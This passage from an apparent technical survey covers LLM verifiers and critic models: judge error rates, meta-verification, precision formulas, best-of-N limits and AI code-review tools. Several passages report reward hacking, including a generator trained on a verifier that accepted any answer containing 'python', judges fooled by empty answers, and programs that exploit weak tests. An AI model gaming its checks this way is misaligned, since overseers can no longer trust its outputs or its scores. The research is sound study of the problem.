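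They also propose using the score to measure progress, so that a developer can stop a run that is going badly. To test this, they correlated the order of the steps with the verifier's scores, where 1 means that the score rises at every step. The average was 0.85 for successful runs and 0.77 for failed ones. Because scores rise almost as steadily in failed runs, a rising score alone is weak evidence that an agent is on the right track. The correlation ignores how high the scores are, however, and in one example the failed run stayed at much lower scores throughout.

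### How often written verdicts are wrong

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran an LLM verifier on a small mathematics model's 500 answers to MATH-500. It accepted 168 wrong answers and rejected 81 correct ones. Gupta and Joshi list its false positive rate as 33.6% and its false negative rate as 16.2%, but these are shares of all 500 answers, which understates both rates. The verifier must have accepted at least 40% of the wrong answers and rejected at least 24% of the correct ones.

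The two counts together are even worse for the verifier, because they imply that its approval was almost no evidence that any of these answers was correct. Under the split most favorable to the verifier, with about 205 correct answers and 295 wrong ones, it would have accepted 60% of the correct answers and 57% of the wrong ones. Under any other split, the difference is smaller or reversed. The verifier rejected one answer of 0.028672 even though it equals the 448/15625 in the answer key.

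Other verifiers do much better in the narrower job of re-examining answers that a rule-based checker has rejected. This is useful because rule-based checkers rarely accept a wrong answer but reject many correct ones. Cai and colleagues reported that a small verifier called TinyV, used in this role, accepted 93% of the correct answers and 3% of the wrong ones. Huang and colleagues gave a similar task to a general reasoning model with 7 billion parameters. It recovered 59% of the correct answers that a rule-based checker had missed, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct.

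The errors matter more when a model trains on the verdicts. Cai and colleagues trained four small models with rewards from either a rule-based checker or an LLM judge. All four had lower average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks when trained with the judge than with the checker. Llama-3.2-3B scored 12.6% before training, 8.7% after training with the judge, and 15.9% after training with the checker.

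A verifier's error rates also depend on the generator and the difficulty of the problem. In a study cited by Gupta and Joshi, a verifier that worked without a reference answer rejected 68% of wrong answers from weaker generators but only 17% from stronger ones, presumably because stronger models make less obvious mistakes. It also rejected 49% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% for the easiest quarter. A developer who tests a judge on easy questions answered by an older, weaker model will therefore overestimate how well it catches wrong answers and accepts correct ones. Judges may also favour outputs from their own model family, and some can be led to approve answers with no content.

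### Verifying the verifier's criticisms

Training a verifier only to give correct verdicts leaves its written reasoning unsupervised. If a proof contains a fatal error in its third line, the verifier can correctly score it 0 because of an imaginary error in the fifth. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) added a second check to address this problem.

The Chinese company DeepSeek built a verifier for mathematical proofs in ordinary language, which have no final answer to compare and no formal code for a program to check. The verifier lists the faults it finds in a proof, then scores it 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it is sound but has minor errors or gaps, and 0 if it is fundamentally flawed. Mathematicians scored a first set of proofs on the same scale, and the verifier was trained by reinforcement learning to match their scores.

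Shao and colleagues then had mathematicians grade the verifier's written analyses and trained a meta-verifier on those grades. It checks whether the faults in an analysis exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

reward = format × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

where format is 1 if the response has the required parts and 0 otherwise, s′ is the verifier's score, s the mathematicians' score and m the meta-verifier's grade. In the example of the imaginary error, s′ and s are both 0, so the old reward was a full 1. If the meta-verifier grades the analysis 0, the new reward is 0.

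On held-out proofs, the average grade of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the meta-verifier assigned those grades and the verifier had been trained to earn high grades from it. Adding the meta-verifier may have made the verifier's criticisms more truthful, but the accuracy of its scores stayed the same.

The meta-verifier also let the system label new proofs without mathematicians. The system generates many analyses of a proof and has the meta-verifier examine each one that reports a fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof gets a 1. The system discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely. Shao and colleagues say the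 labels agreed well with expert judgement, but give no figure.

They also trained the generator to assess its own proofs. Without this training, it tended to rate a proof as correct even when the separate verifier easily found flaws. The new reward weights proof quality at 0.76 and self-assessment accuracy at 0.24. A worthless proof gets 0 if the model rates it as perfect, but 0.24 if the model correctly explains why it fails. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets 1.

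For the hardest problems, the system starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses. It uses the reported faults to write improved versions, for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 checks. Mathematicians graded the best proof for each problem. The system solved five of the six problems in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It solved four of the six problems in the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad and earned partial credit on a fifth. On the 12 problems in the 2024 Putnam competition for American undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90.

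Every fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks, and for the other problems the model usually identified the real faults in the proofs. This is encouraging, since a verifier that accepted bad proofs would have ended the search too early. But the three contests had only 24 problems in total, too few to estimate how often a wrong proof would pass. The 64 checks also come from one model, so a kind of error that it always fails to detect would pass all of them.

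### More answers or more checks

Each written check uses computation that could have gone into another answer. Earlier studies often compared a vote over N answers with a verifier's choice among N answers, which ignores the cost of the checks. Singhi and colleagues compared the two at equal cost. If one solution costs 1 unit and one check costs λ units, then S solutions with V checks each cost

C = S(1 + λV)

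The trained verifier's checks were about twice as long as the solutions, so λ = 2. Generating one solution and checking it 32 times therefore takes 65 times as much compute as generating the solution alone. With the compute needed for four solutions checked this way, a system could generate 260 unchecked solutions and take a vote over them.

The test used 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset, with Llama 3.1 8B as both generator and verifier. The verifier matched the accuracy of majority voting with a quarter as many solutions, but it needed eight times as much total computation to do so. Voting stopped improving at around 128 solutions. The verifier could still improve accuracy beyond that point, but a gain of 3.8% over the best voting result took 128 times the computation. The pattern was similar for larger models, for a reasoning model and on science questions.

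Checks are a better use of compute on hard problems, where the most common answer is more often wrong. On the hardest ones, the verifier achieved a relative improvement of up to 30% over voting. Singhi and colleagues also found that, as the compute budget grows, the number of solutions should grow 1.5 to 2 times as fast as the number of checks per solution. At the upper end, a system with eight times the budget would sample about four times as many solutions and check each about twice as often.

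Montgomery and colleagues got a similar result six months later, when they compared their small scoring verifier with the generative verifier Heimdall. When Heimdall checked each solution twice, it overtook the small verifier combined with a vote at roughly the compute needed to sample 35 solutions. With one check per solution, it never caught up, even with 128 solutions. They explain that checks add so little at first because a vote already finds the right answer to most problems that the generator can solve, so a verifier has to overrule wrong majorities without overruling right ones.

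Both studies concern short answers, which can be put to a vote with almost no extra computation. Agent runs, essays and proofs can't be, so without a checker the extra attempts are useless because the system has no way to choose among them. The relative costs differ too. Singhi and colleagues used the same model to produce and check answers, whereas Kwok and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lighter model, to judge runs by GPT-5.5. A developer in that position should compare the price of another run with the price of another round of checks, and look first at how often the existing runs include a success. On SWE-bench Verified, even perfect selection among the three runs would have left 15.6% of the tasks unsolved, and only more or better attempts could reduce that share.

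## How an imperfect verifier limits filtering and resampling

With a perfect verifier, a system could solve any problem that its generator sometimes solves by sampling until the verifier accepts an answer. If the generator solves a problem 10% of the time, 50 attempts have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of including at least one correct answer. An imperfect verifier may accept a wrong answer before the generator produces a correct one. If the imaginary checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones is used with this generator, the first answer it accepts is right only 25% of the time, and allowing more attempts does not improve that figure.

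### Precision and verifier gain

The 25% comes from a short formula. Let p be the share of the generator's answers that are correct, t the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts, and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts (the false acceptance rate). Of all answers, a share pt is both correct and accepted, and a share (1 − p)f is wrong but accepted. The precision of acceptance is therefore

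precision = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

For p = 0.1, t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the formula gives 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.27) = 25%. For p = 0.7, it gives 87.5%, as in the earlier example with 1,000 outputs. The number of attempts does not appear in the formula because each attempt at a question is a fresh draw. An answer that passes on the twentieth attempt is therefore as likely to be right as one that passes on the first.

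Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, subtract the generator's own accuracy from this precision and call the result verifier gain:

gain = precision − p

When a system returns only the answers its verifier accepts, the gain in accuracy can depend heavily on how accurate the generator already is.

| Generator's accuracy | Precision | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
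| 10% | 25% | 15 |
| 30% | 56% | 26 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 |
| 70% | 87.5% | 17.5 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |

A verifier's accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right, can be a misleading measure of how much filtering helps. If a generator is right 90% of the time, a verifier that accepts every output is also 90% accurate, but filtering with it improves nothing. Filtering raises the share of correct outputs only if the verifier accepts correct outputs at a higher rate (t) than incorrect ones (f).

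Lu and colleagues tested whether gain predicts how much resampling improves results. They took the three smallest models from each of four families and paired each of the 12 as generator with each as verifier, for 144 pairs. For each problem in nine datasets, the generator tried until the verifier accepted an answer, up to ten times. If the verifier rejected all ten, the last one counted. The predicted and actual improvements correlated considerably more strongly with ten attempts than with three, as expected from a formula that describes unlimited resampling. A developer can therefore compare pairs of models by judging one batch of answers to problems with known solutions, which takes much less computation than running full resampling for each pair.

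Lu and colleagues found larger gains on Sudoku, logic puzzles and mathematics problems than on questions that test knowledge. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than solving one, because the verifier only has to find repeated digits. Checking a statement about a historical event requires much the same facts as generating it. The online shop's question about its return limit is also a knowledge question. Gains also tended to be larger when the generator and verifier came from different model families.

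### Dropping rejected answers or trying again

A system can drop a rejected answer and leave the question unanswered (or pass it to a person), or it can generate another answer. The two methods give the same precision on a single question but different precision on a mixture of easy and hard questions, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a generator has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions and a 10% chance for each of 500 hard ones, and the verifier again has t = 0.9 and f = 0.3. On the first attempts, the verifier accepts 405 correct and 15 wrong answers to the easy questions, and 45 correct and 135 wrong answers to the hard ones. A system that drops the rejected answers releases 600, of which 450, or 75%, are correct.

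Of the 400 questions that still have no accepted answer, 320 are hard. If the system retries all 400 until each has an answer that passes the verifier, every question gets an answer, but most of the additional answers are wrong. The table shows the results as the number of allowed attempts increases, rounded to whole questions.

| Attempts allowed | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Share of answers that are correct |
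|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (dropping) | 450 | 150 | 400 | 75% |
| 2 | 544 | 239 | 218 | 69% |
| 3 | 572 | 294 | 133 | 66% |
| 5 | 594 | 353 | 54 | 63% |
| 10 | 606 | 389 | 6 | 61% |
| Unlimited | 607 | 393 | 0 | 61% |

Unlimited resampling gives 157 more correct answers than dropping rejected answers, but also 243 more wrong ones. Nearly all of the extra wrong answers are to hard questions, where the generator produces nine wrong answers for each correct one and the verifier accepts 30% of the wrong ones.

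The best number of attempts depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If it does as much harm as a correct answer does good, a second attempt is barely worth making, because it adds 94 correct answers and 89 wrong ones. A third adds 29 correct answers and 56 wrong ones, so the system should stop at two. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, the system should stop at one. At four times the harm, even the first attempt does more harm than good, so the system should not answer at all.

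The example also shows that verifier gain can overstate the improvement from resampling. Over all 1,000 questions, the generator is right half the time and 75% of the accepted first attempts are correct, so the gain is 25 points. Resampling raises accuracy by only 11 points because it gives every question equal weight, while the 75% comes mostly from easy questions, whose answers pass more often. Lu and colleagues' correlation shows that gain ranks pairs of models well, but it doesn't show that gain predicts the size of the improvement. A developer who needs that prediction can compute the precision for each question and average the results.

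### Why a weak model cannot catch up by sampling more

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) measured this ceiling for programs in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They sampled at least 200 solutions per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 per task on MBPP. They used the benchmarks' original unit tests as the verifier, then checked whether the programs that passed were correct using the much larger test sets from the extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

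In one HumanEval task, for instance, a function must return the positive numbers in a list. One model's program also cut off everything after the decimal point. It passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers, but it failed the extended tests. A system that resamples until the original tests pass would have returned this incorrect program.

The weaker a model was at a single attempt, the larger the share of its passing programs that turned out to be wrong. For many of the models, this put the ceiling below what OpenAI's GPT-4o achieved with one attempt and no verifier at all. Such a model can't match GPT-4o by resampling against these tests, even with unlimited compute. The general condition is that

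accuracy of the strong model > precision of the weak model's accepted answers

The precision formula predicts that a larger share of a weaker model's passing programs will be wrong, even if wrong programs by weak and strong models pass equally often, because the weaker model writes more wrong programs. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile programs that exploit gaps in the tests. That may be true, but it isn't needed to explain the pattern.

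Much of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks analysed, fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct, and the gap between weak and strong models was wider on these tasks. Better tests would therefore raise the maximum accuracy that resampling can reach.

They also looked for the best number of attempts when wrong programs are penalized. A correct program earned 1 point, a wrong one that passed the verifier lost a fixed number of points, and no answer scored 0. With a 4-point penalty, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though extra attempts lost no points in themselves. With a 10-point penalty, a theoretical model they fitted to the same benchmark gave zero as the best number for almost every generator.

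Like the invented example, that theoretical model divides tasks into easy and hard ones, and its measured values are close to the invented ones. Llama 3.1 8B solved the easier 58% of HumanEval tasks with probability 0.87 and the harder 42% with probability 0.13. The tests passed every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. At these rates, a single unchecked attempt is right 56% of the time. By the precision formula, dropping programs that fail the tests leaves 84% correct among the rest. If failed programs are instead resampled without limit until one passes, every task gets an answer, and about 72% of the answers are correct.

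For the Code Llama and Command families, the share of wrong programs rose much more slowly with the number of attempts than for other generators, so extra attempts were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. People wrote the tests in their study, and those tests never rejected a correct program. In practice, a model often has to write the tests, which may also reject correct programs.

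### What the ROC curve determines

For a verifier that gives a score, the ROC curve plots t (vertical axis) against f (horizontal axis) at every threshold. When the threshold is so low that everything passes, both rates are 1, which is the top right corner. As the threshold rises, both rates fall, and the curve moves towards the bottom left corner, where nothing passes.

*ROC-n-reroll* (Dorner, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proves that, for a given question, the verifier's ROC curve and the generator's accuracy p fully determine the accuracy of resampling and best-of-N. The verifier's other properties, such as its size or whether it writes out its reasoning, affect the result only by changing that curve.

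For resampling, each threshold has a precision, given by the formula above, and a cost. The average number of attempts until an answer passes is

attempts = 1 / (pt + (1 − p)f)

The next table applies both formulas to a hard question with p = 0.1 and an invented verifier.

| Threshold | t | f | t / f | Average attempts | Accepted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 30% | 3 | 2.8 | 25% |
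| Strict | 50% | 10% | 5 | 7.1 | 36% |
| Very strict | 10% | 1% | 10 | 53 | 53% |
| Strictest | 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 526 | 53% |

Raising the threshold helps as long as wrong answers drop out faster than correct ones. Between the last two rows, they drop out at the same rate, so the system makes ten times as many attempts for no gain. The ratio t/f at very high thresholds is the slope s of the ROC curve where it leaves the bottom left corner, and the highest accuracy that the system approaches with ever stricter thresholds is

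limit = sp / (sp + 1 − p)

Suppose 10% of a model's answers are correct, and a correct answer is 10 times as likely as a wrong one to get the verifier's highest scores. If we sample more and more answers and keep the highest-scoring one, the chance that it is correct approaches a limit of 1 / 1.9, or about 53%. The limit is 100% only if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one.

Best-of-N has the same limit, although it uses no threshold. It returns a wrong answer when one of the N answers is wrong and the other N − 1 all score lower. Adding up this probability over all the scores that a wrong answer might get, Dorner and colleagues obtain

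accuracy = 1 − N(1 − p) ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

where ψ(f) = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − t(f)) is the chance that a random answer scores below the threshold with false acceptance rate f. With a perfect verifier, this becomes 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct.

With two samples, the formula gives an improvement over a single sample of p(1 − p)(2 × AUROC − 1), which depends on the area under the whole curve. By the thousandth sample, the benefit of adding one depends on only one corner of the curve, so two verifiers with the same AUROC can perform equally well with a few samples and very differently with many.

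For the same reason, a developer can't predict the final accuracy by extending the trend from a small trial. Dorner and colleagues prove that, whatever the results of resampling up to a given number of attempts, the final accuracy could still be 0% or 100%. Even if the ROC curve is concave, meaning that its slope never increases from left to right, the final accuracy could lie anywhere between the current level and 100%. The only remedy is to measure the corner of the curve directly, which takes many labelled answers. At a false acceptance rate of 0.1%, a developer needs about 10,000 wrong answers to observe ten that pass.

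The researchers tested the theory by sampling and scoring 1,000 answers to each of several GSM8K questions, with Qwen3 and Llama models as generators and verifiers. The predicted accuracies closely matched the observed ones. For one question, a larger and a smaller verifier gave almost the same accuracy up to three samples, then diverged. The proofs cover one question at a time, but the same pattern appeared in averages over all of GSM8K, where verifiers with 4 and 32 billion parameters gave similar accuracy at first and diverged as the number of samples grew.

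They also found that resampling reaches a given accuracy with fewer samples than best-of-N, and proved this for concave curves. Resampling stops as soon as an answer is good enough, while best-of-N always generates all N. Across all of GSM8K and MATH-500, the difference was visible with few samples and disappeared with many. However, best-of-N can generate its samples in parallel, and the developer knows in advance how much compute it will use.

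The results of filtering and resampling depend on the generator as well as the verifier's ROC curve. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this work to include the generator's coverage, which is roughly how much probability it assigns to good answers. The paper shows how coverage and the ROC curve together determine how far a sampling method falls short of the best possible one.

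### How the highest score comes to pick out mistakes

Best-of-N accuracy can fall as N grows, rather than level off. Suppose that a verifier ranks answers perfectly, except that it scores 1% of wrong answers above every correct one because they contain a certain flaw, such as a confident appeal to a theorem that does not exist. The generator again solves the question 10% of the time, so 0.9% of its answers have this flaw.

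| Samples | At least one flawed answer among them | Best-of-N is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 9% | 60% |
| 30 | 24% | 73% |
| 100 | 60% | 40% |
| 500 | 99% | 1% |

When a system returns the answer its verifier scores highest, drawing more samples helps at first because they are more likely to include a correct answer. Later, more samples mainly increase the chance of including a rare flawed answer that the verifier overrates and scores above the correct ones, and the system returns that answer instead.

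Resampling until an answer passes a moderate threshold would be much safer here. If the threshold accepts every correct answer and only 1% of wrong ones, the accepted answer is right 92% of the time, after about nine attempts on average. The same verifier can therefore be excellent as a filter but useless for choosing among 500 answers.

Dorner and colleagues show that best-of-N accuracy on a question can fall with more samples only if the ROC curve is not concave. In the example, the curve starts flat, because the highest scores all belong to wrong answers, and then rises steeply. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier for grade-school problems may have had this fault, since best-of-N accuracy declined beyond 400 samples. Average accuracy can fall only if accuracy falls on some questions, so unless the decline was noise, wrong answers must have been overrepresented among the top scores on at least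 a few questions.

### False acceptance rates change with the generator

Both t and f, which have been held fixed so far, change with the generator and the difficulty of the question. In the study by Zhou and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi cite, the verifier rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak generators but 17% of those from strong ones, so f rose from 0.32 to 0.83.

To see how this affects the gain, suppose the verifier accepts 90% of correct answers in both cases, and the weak generator is right 40% of the time and the strong one 70%. Precision is then 65% for the weak generator, a gain of 25 points, and 72% for the strong one, a gain of less than 2 points. The strong generator's accepted answers are still more reliable, in line with Stroebl and colleagues' results, but the verifier contributes almost nothing to their reliability. A developer who switches to a better generator and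 keeps the old verifier could easily miss this, because overall accuracy goes up.

The same verifier also accepted a much smaller share of correct answers on hard problems, with t = 0.51 for the hardest quarter and t = 0.994 for the easiest. Using these rates in the example with 1,000 questions, with f still at 0.3, lowers the accuracy of unlimited resampling from 61% to 56%. The verifier rejects about half of the few correct answers to hard questions, so the system is even more likely to end up with a wrong one.

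A developer should therefore estimate t and f on the current generator's own answers, separately for easy and hard questions, and repeat this whenever the generator changes.

### Verdicts as training rewards

A generator trained on a verifier's verdicts can learn to produce whatever the verifier accepts, so the kind of error matters more than its frequency. Dorner and colleagues prove that, as the penalty for departing from the original model shrinks to zero, the best policy under such training produces the same answers as resampling until the verifier accepts. This suggests that the ceiling on resampling may also apply to training. Random errors do relatively little damage because they reward no particular behaviour. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 when the rewards were reversed for 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with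 correct rewards, although Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%. Errors that the generator can trigger at will are far more harmful. When Egashira and colleagues (2026) had the verifier accept any answer containing the word "python", the trained model's accuracy on arithmetic tasks was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When another trigger worked only half the time, the model did not learn to exploit it.

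## Critic models: written criticism for people and for revision

If a verifier gives a program a score of 0.2, the programmer learns that something is probably wrong but still has to search the whole program for it. A critic model describes the faults in words and usually attaches each comment to the relevant passage. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a program that should open only files inside a folder called `/safedir`, but checks only whether the file's path starts with that text. The critic quoted the check and warned that files in a similarly named folder would also pass. A programmer can confirm this in seconds, because `/safedir2` also starts with `/safedir`.

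The reader can test the claim in each comment and so does not have to trust the critic. A critic can therefore be useful even if many of its comments are wrong, as long as checking a comment takes much less time than finding the fault unaided. A model can also use the criticism to rewrite the output.

### Learning from human critiques

The first critic models learned by imitating human critiques. For *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues paid people to critique a model's summaries and trained the model to write similar critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. One summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique was that it should have mentioned that the setting is a video game. The researchers also trained the same model to write summaries, predict whether a summary had a flaw, judge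 whether a critique was helpful, and revise a summary in response to a critique.

To test the critic, Saunders and colleagues asked people to find as many flaws as they could in summaries of longer texts. Some summaries contained a flaw that another person had planted. People who saw eight critiques by the model found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for those who worked without critiques. Each figure has a standard error of about 5 points, so the improvement is probably real but its size is uncertain. With critiques, people found at least one flaw in 78% of the summaries written by the model itself, up from 54% without them.

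Readers might have accepted whatever the model suggested, so the people who wrote the misleading summaries checked the critiques. They judged 71% valid when readers had the model's help and 73% when they did not. But the readers were told to read only as much of the text as they needed, so the critic may have helped them more than it would help someone who reads everything.

Saunders and colleagues also found that their models could often recognise a flawed summary without being able to explain the flaw, and this gap did not clearly narrow in larger models. A critic may therefore fail to produce a useful criticism of an output that a verifier built from the same model would reject.

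### Training on planted bugs

OpenAI's next critic, CriticGPT, learned from human ratings instead of human examples. A person who rates critiques of a program may not know that it contains a bug, and then can't tell that a critique missed it. McAleese and colleagues solved this by planting bugs:

1. A contractor edits a program written by ChatGPT to insert a subtle bug, and describes the bug as a reviewer would.
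2. The contractor runs an existing critic on the program and checks that it misses the bug in at least one of three attempts.
3. The contractor compares several critiques of the program and rates whether they catch the bug, whether they invent others, and how helpful they are overall.
4. The researchers train a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then train the critic by reinforcement learning to write critiques that the reward model scores highly.

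Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because raters agreed less often about which critique was better.

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases on programs with naturally occurring errors. CriticGPT also caught more planted bugs than contractors with a median of five years' Python experience, who spent about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors found fewer bugs mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and also because they did not know some of the software libraries.

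These results are from 2024 and cover only short, single-file programs. People had already noticed all the "natural" errors, so the 63% does not measure how well the critic finds natural errors that people overlook. A separate experiment tested this more directly. It used answers from ChatGPT's training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater read the answer with the critique and substantially lowered the rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to 6% of the answers first rated flawless. The difference is partly because the critic picked out the more doubtful answers, which is useful in itself, and perhaps partly because a written objection sways the reader.

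### More real bugs or fewer invented ones

A critic that makes more claims catches more bugs and also invents more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off after training. For each program, their system generates 28 critiques and selects the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

Suppose a critique of two passages has a reward score of 1.0 and a critique of five passages has a score of 0.4. If λ = 0.1 is added for each passage, the shorter critique ranks higher, with 1.2 against 0.9. If λ = 0.3, the longer one ranks higher, with 1.9 against 1.6. A developer can therefore make the critic comment on more or fewer passages without retraining it. McAleese and colleagues could measure the trade-off but did not know which setting was best for people reading the critiques.

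Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented or trivial ones, though still more than contractors who worked without it. They often deleted comments but seldom added any, so such a team is likely to miss any bug that the critic misses.

The best setting depends on how long it takes to check a comment and how much harm a bug does. Suppose a program has 20 bugs. One critic makes 42 comments and finds 14 of the bugs, and another makes 12 comments and finds 9. Each bug found accounts for one comment, and the reader takes five minutes to check each comment.

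| | Long review | Short review | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 42 | 12 | 30 |
| Bugs found | 14 (70%) | 9 (45%) | 5 |
| False alarms | 28 | 3 | 25 |
| Share of comments that are right | 33% | 75% | 17% |
| Reading time | 210 minutes | 60 minutes | 150 minutes |
| Reading time per bug | 15 minutes | 6.7 minutes | 30 minutes |

The last column shows what the reader gets from the extra comments. Finding five more bugs takes 150 more minutes, so the long review is worth reading only if finding a bug now saves more than 30 minutes later. Catching a security hole in a payment system easily saves that much time, but catching a bug in a script that someone will run once probably doesn't.

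The calculation also assumes that the reader checks all 42 comments. A reader with time to check only 12 of them, chosen at random, would find four bugs on average, fewer than half as many as with the short review. The long review also loses its advantage if repeated false alarms lead the reader to dismiss more than about a third of its correct comments (5 of 14).

Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe how OpenAI applies the same reasoning to its code reviewer. The value of a comment is

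P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

The last term covers harm beyond the checking time, such as lost trust. If that harm is equivalent to two minutes per false alarm, the 30 extra comments are worth reading only if catching a bug saves more than 40 minutes. OpenAI chose a setting that finds somewhat fewer bugs but raises fewer false alarms, reasoning that developers stop using a noisy tool. For checks on a model in training, it prefers the opposite setting, because no person has to read the comments.

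### Code review as a product

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared project as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the code. AI agents now write so many of these that people struggle to review them, and several companies sell critics for the job. Unlike CriticGPT, these newer critics can usually search the whole project, and some can run the code.

OpenAI found that both abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical issues with fewer false alarms, and that special training helped further. OpenAI reports that its reviewer handled more than 100,000 outside pull requests a day in October 2025. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Of those comments, 46% led the author to change the code, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

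Anthropic's code review system uses a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel and then check each other's findings to remove false alarms. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the share of the company's own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. The system found issues in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines, averaging 7.5 issues, and engineers marked fewer than 1% of its findings as incorrect. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Humans still decide whether to approve or block a change.

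Neither company's figures show how many bugs the reviewers missed. Independent researchers have estimated this by comparing the tools' comments with issues that people raised. Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, collected 234 such issues from 184 pull requests and wrote a test for each with the help of an LLM. A tool reviews the pull request, a coding agent revises the code using only the tool's comments, and the tool gets credit if the revised code passes the test. The last column below gives the number of comments per credited issue.

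| Tool | Comments | Issues credited | Comments per issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 1,336 | 32.1% | 18 |
| Devin | 1,344 | 24.8% | 23 |
| PR-Agent | 524 | 23.1% | 10 |
| Codex | 324 | 20.1% | 7 |

All four tools together covered 41.5% of the issues. These figures probably understate how many issues the tools identified, because 82% of the tests check for particular changes in the code's text instead of running it. In one case, a person and Claude Code both flagged the length limit on a database field. The person wanted a field type without a limit, but Claude Code suggested a higher limit, so the test failed. On the 42 issues whose tests run the code, Codex, Claude Code and PR-Agent all scored 38.1%, although Claude Code made four times as many comments as Codex.

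In other tests, too, these tools missed at least half of what people caught. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) reports that eight models found 15% to 31% of the issues human reviewers had flagged. All eight did worse when their prompt included more of the surrounding code. This seems to contradict OpenAI's finding about access to the whole project, but Kumar's models received a fixed text of 2,000 to 2,500 tokens, whereas OpenAI's reviewer could look up whatever it needed.

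*CodeReviewBench* (Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study, measures what developers do after a review. An LLM judged whether developers acted on each suggestion in several hundred thousand GitHub pull requests. Cubic had the highest precision, with developers acting on 75.5% of its suggestions, and it covered 46.6% of the issues that developers went on to fix. CodeRabbit had the highest coverage, 49.9%, but its combined score implies a precision of only about 55%. True coverage is lower for both tools because the study doesn't count bugs that neither the tool nor the developer noticed. Two of the study's authors work for companies whose tools it ranks.

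### How many comments are right

Estimates of how often the tools' comments are right range from 7% to over 99%, largely because each study used different criteria for correctness.

| Who or what decides | Comments judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers who mark a finding as incorrect | Anthropic's reviewer, on its own code | Under 1% incorrect |
| Two researchers who read the code | 92 comments by four tools | 84% useful |
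| Experts who read the code | 150 comments by 11 tools | 61% identify a real issue |
| Developers who change the code in response | OpenAI's reviewer | 46% to 53% |
| Developers who change the code in response | The most precise of 15 tools on GitHub | 75.5% |
| A fixed list of known issues | Claude Code and Codex | 7% to 28% |

The last row comes from *OpenCodeReview* (2026), which presents a rival tool. Scoring against a fixed list of issues counts a valid comment as a false alarm if the list's compilers missed the issue. Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues found 41 concerns that at least three tools had raised independently but that were missing from their own expert list of 136 issues. Anthropic's figure undercounts false alarms, since an engineer can ignore a wrong comment without marking it as incorrect. Counting the comments that lead developers to change their code is also imperfect, because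 developers skip valid comments when they are busy and may follow trivial ones because they are easy to fix.

The 61% and 84% figures are probably the most relevant to readers, though both samples are small. The 84% comes from only six pull requests, and "useful" there includes suggestions for improvement as well as real faults.

These figures also don't show whether a critic can replace a human reviewer. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, found that projects merged 45.2% of the pull requests that only bots had commented on, compared with 68.4% of those that only people had commented on. They attribute the lower rate to noisy comments, but they identified noise mainly by the absence of certain keywords. A project may also leave a pull request to the bots because nobody wants the change.

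### Rewriting an answer from criticism

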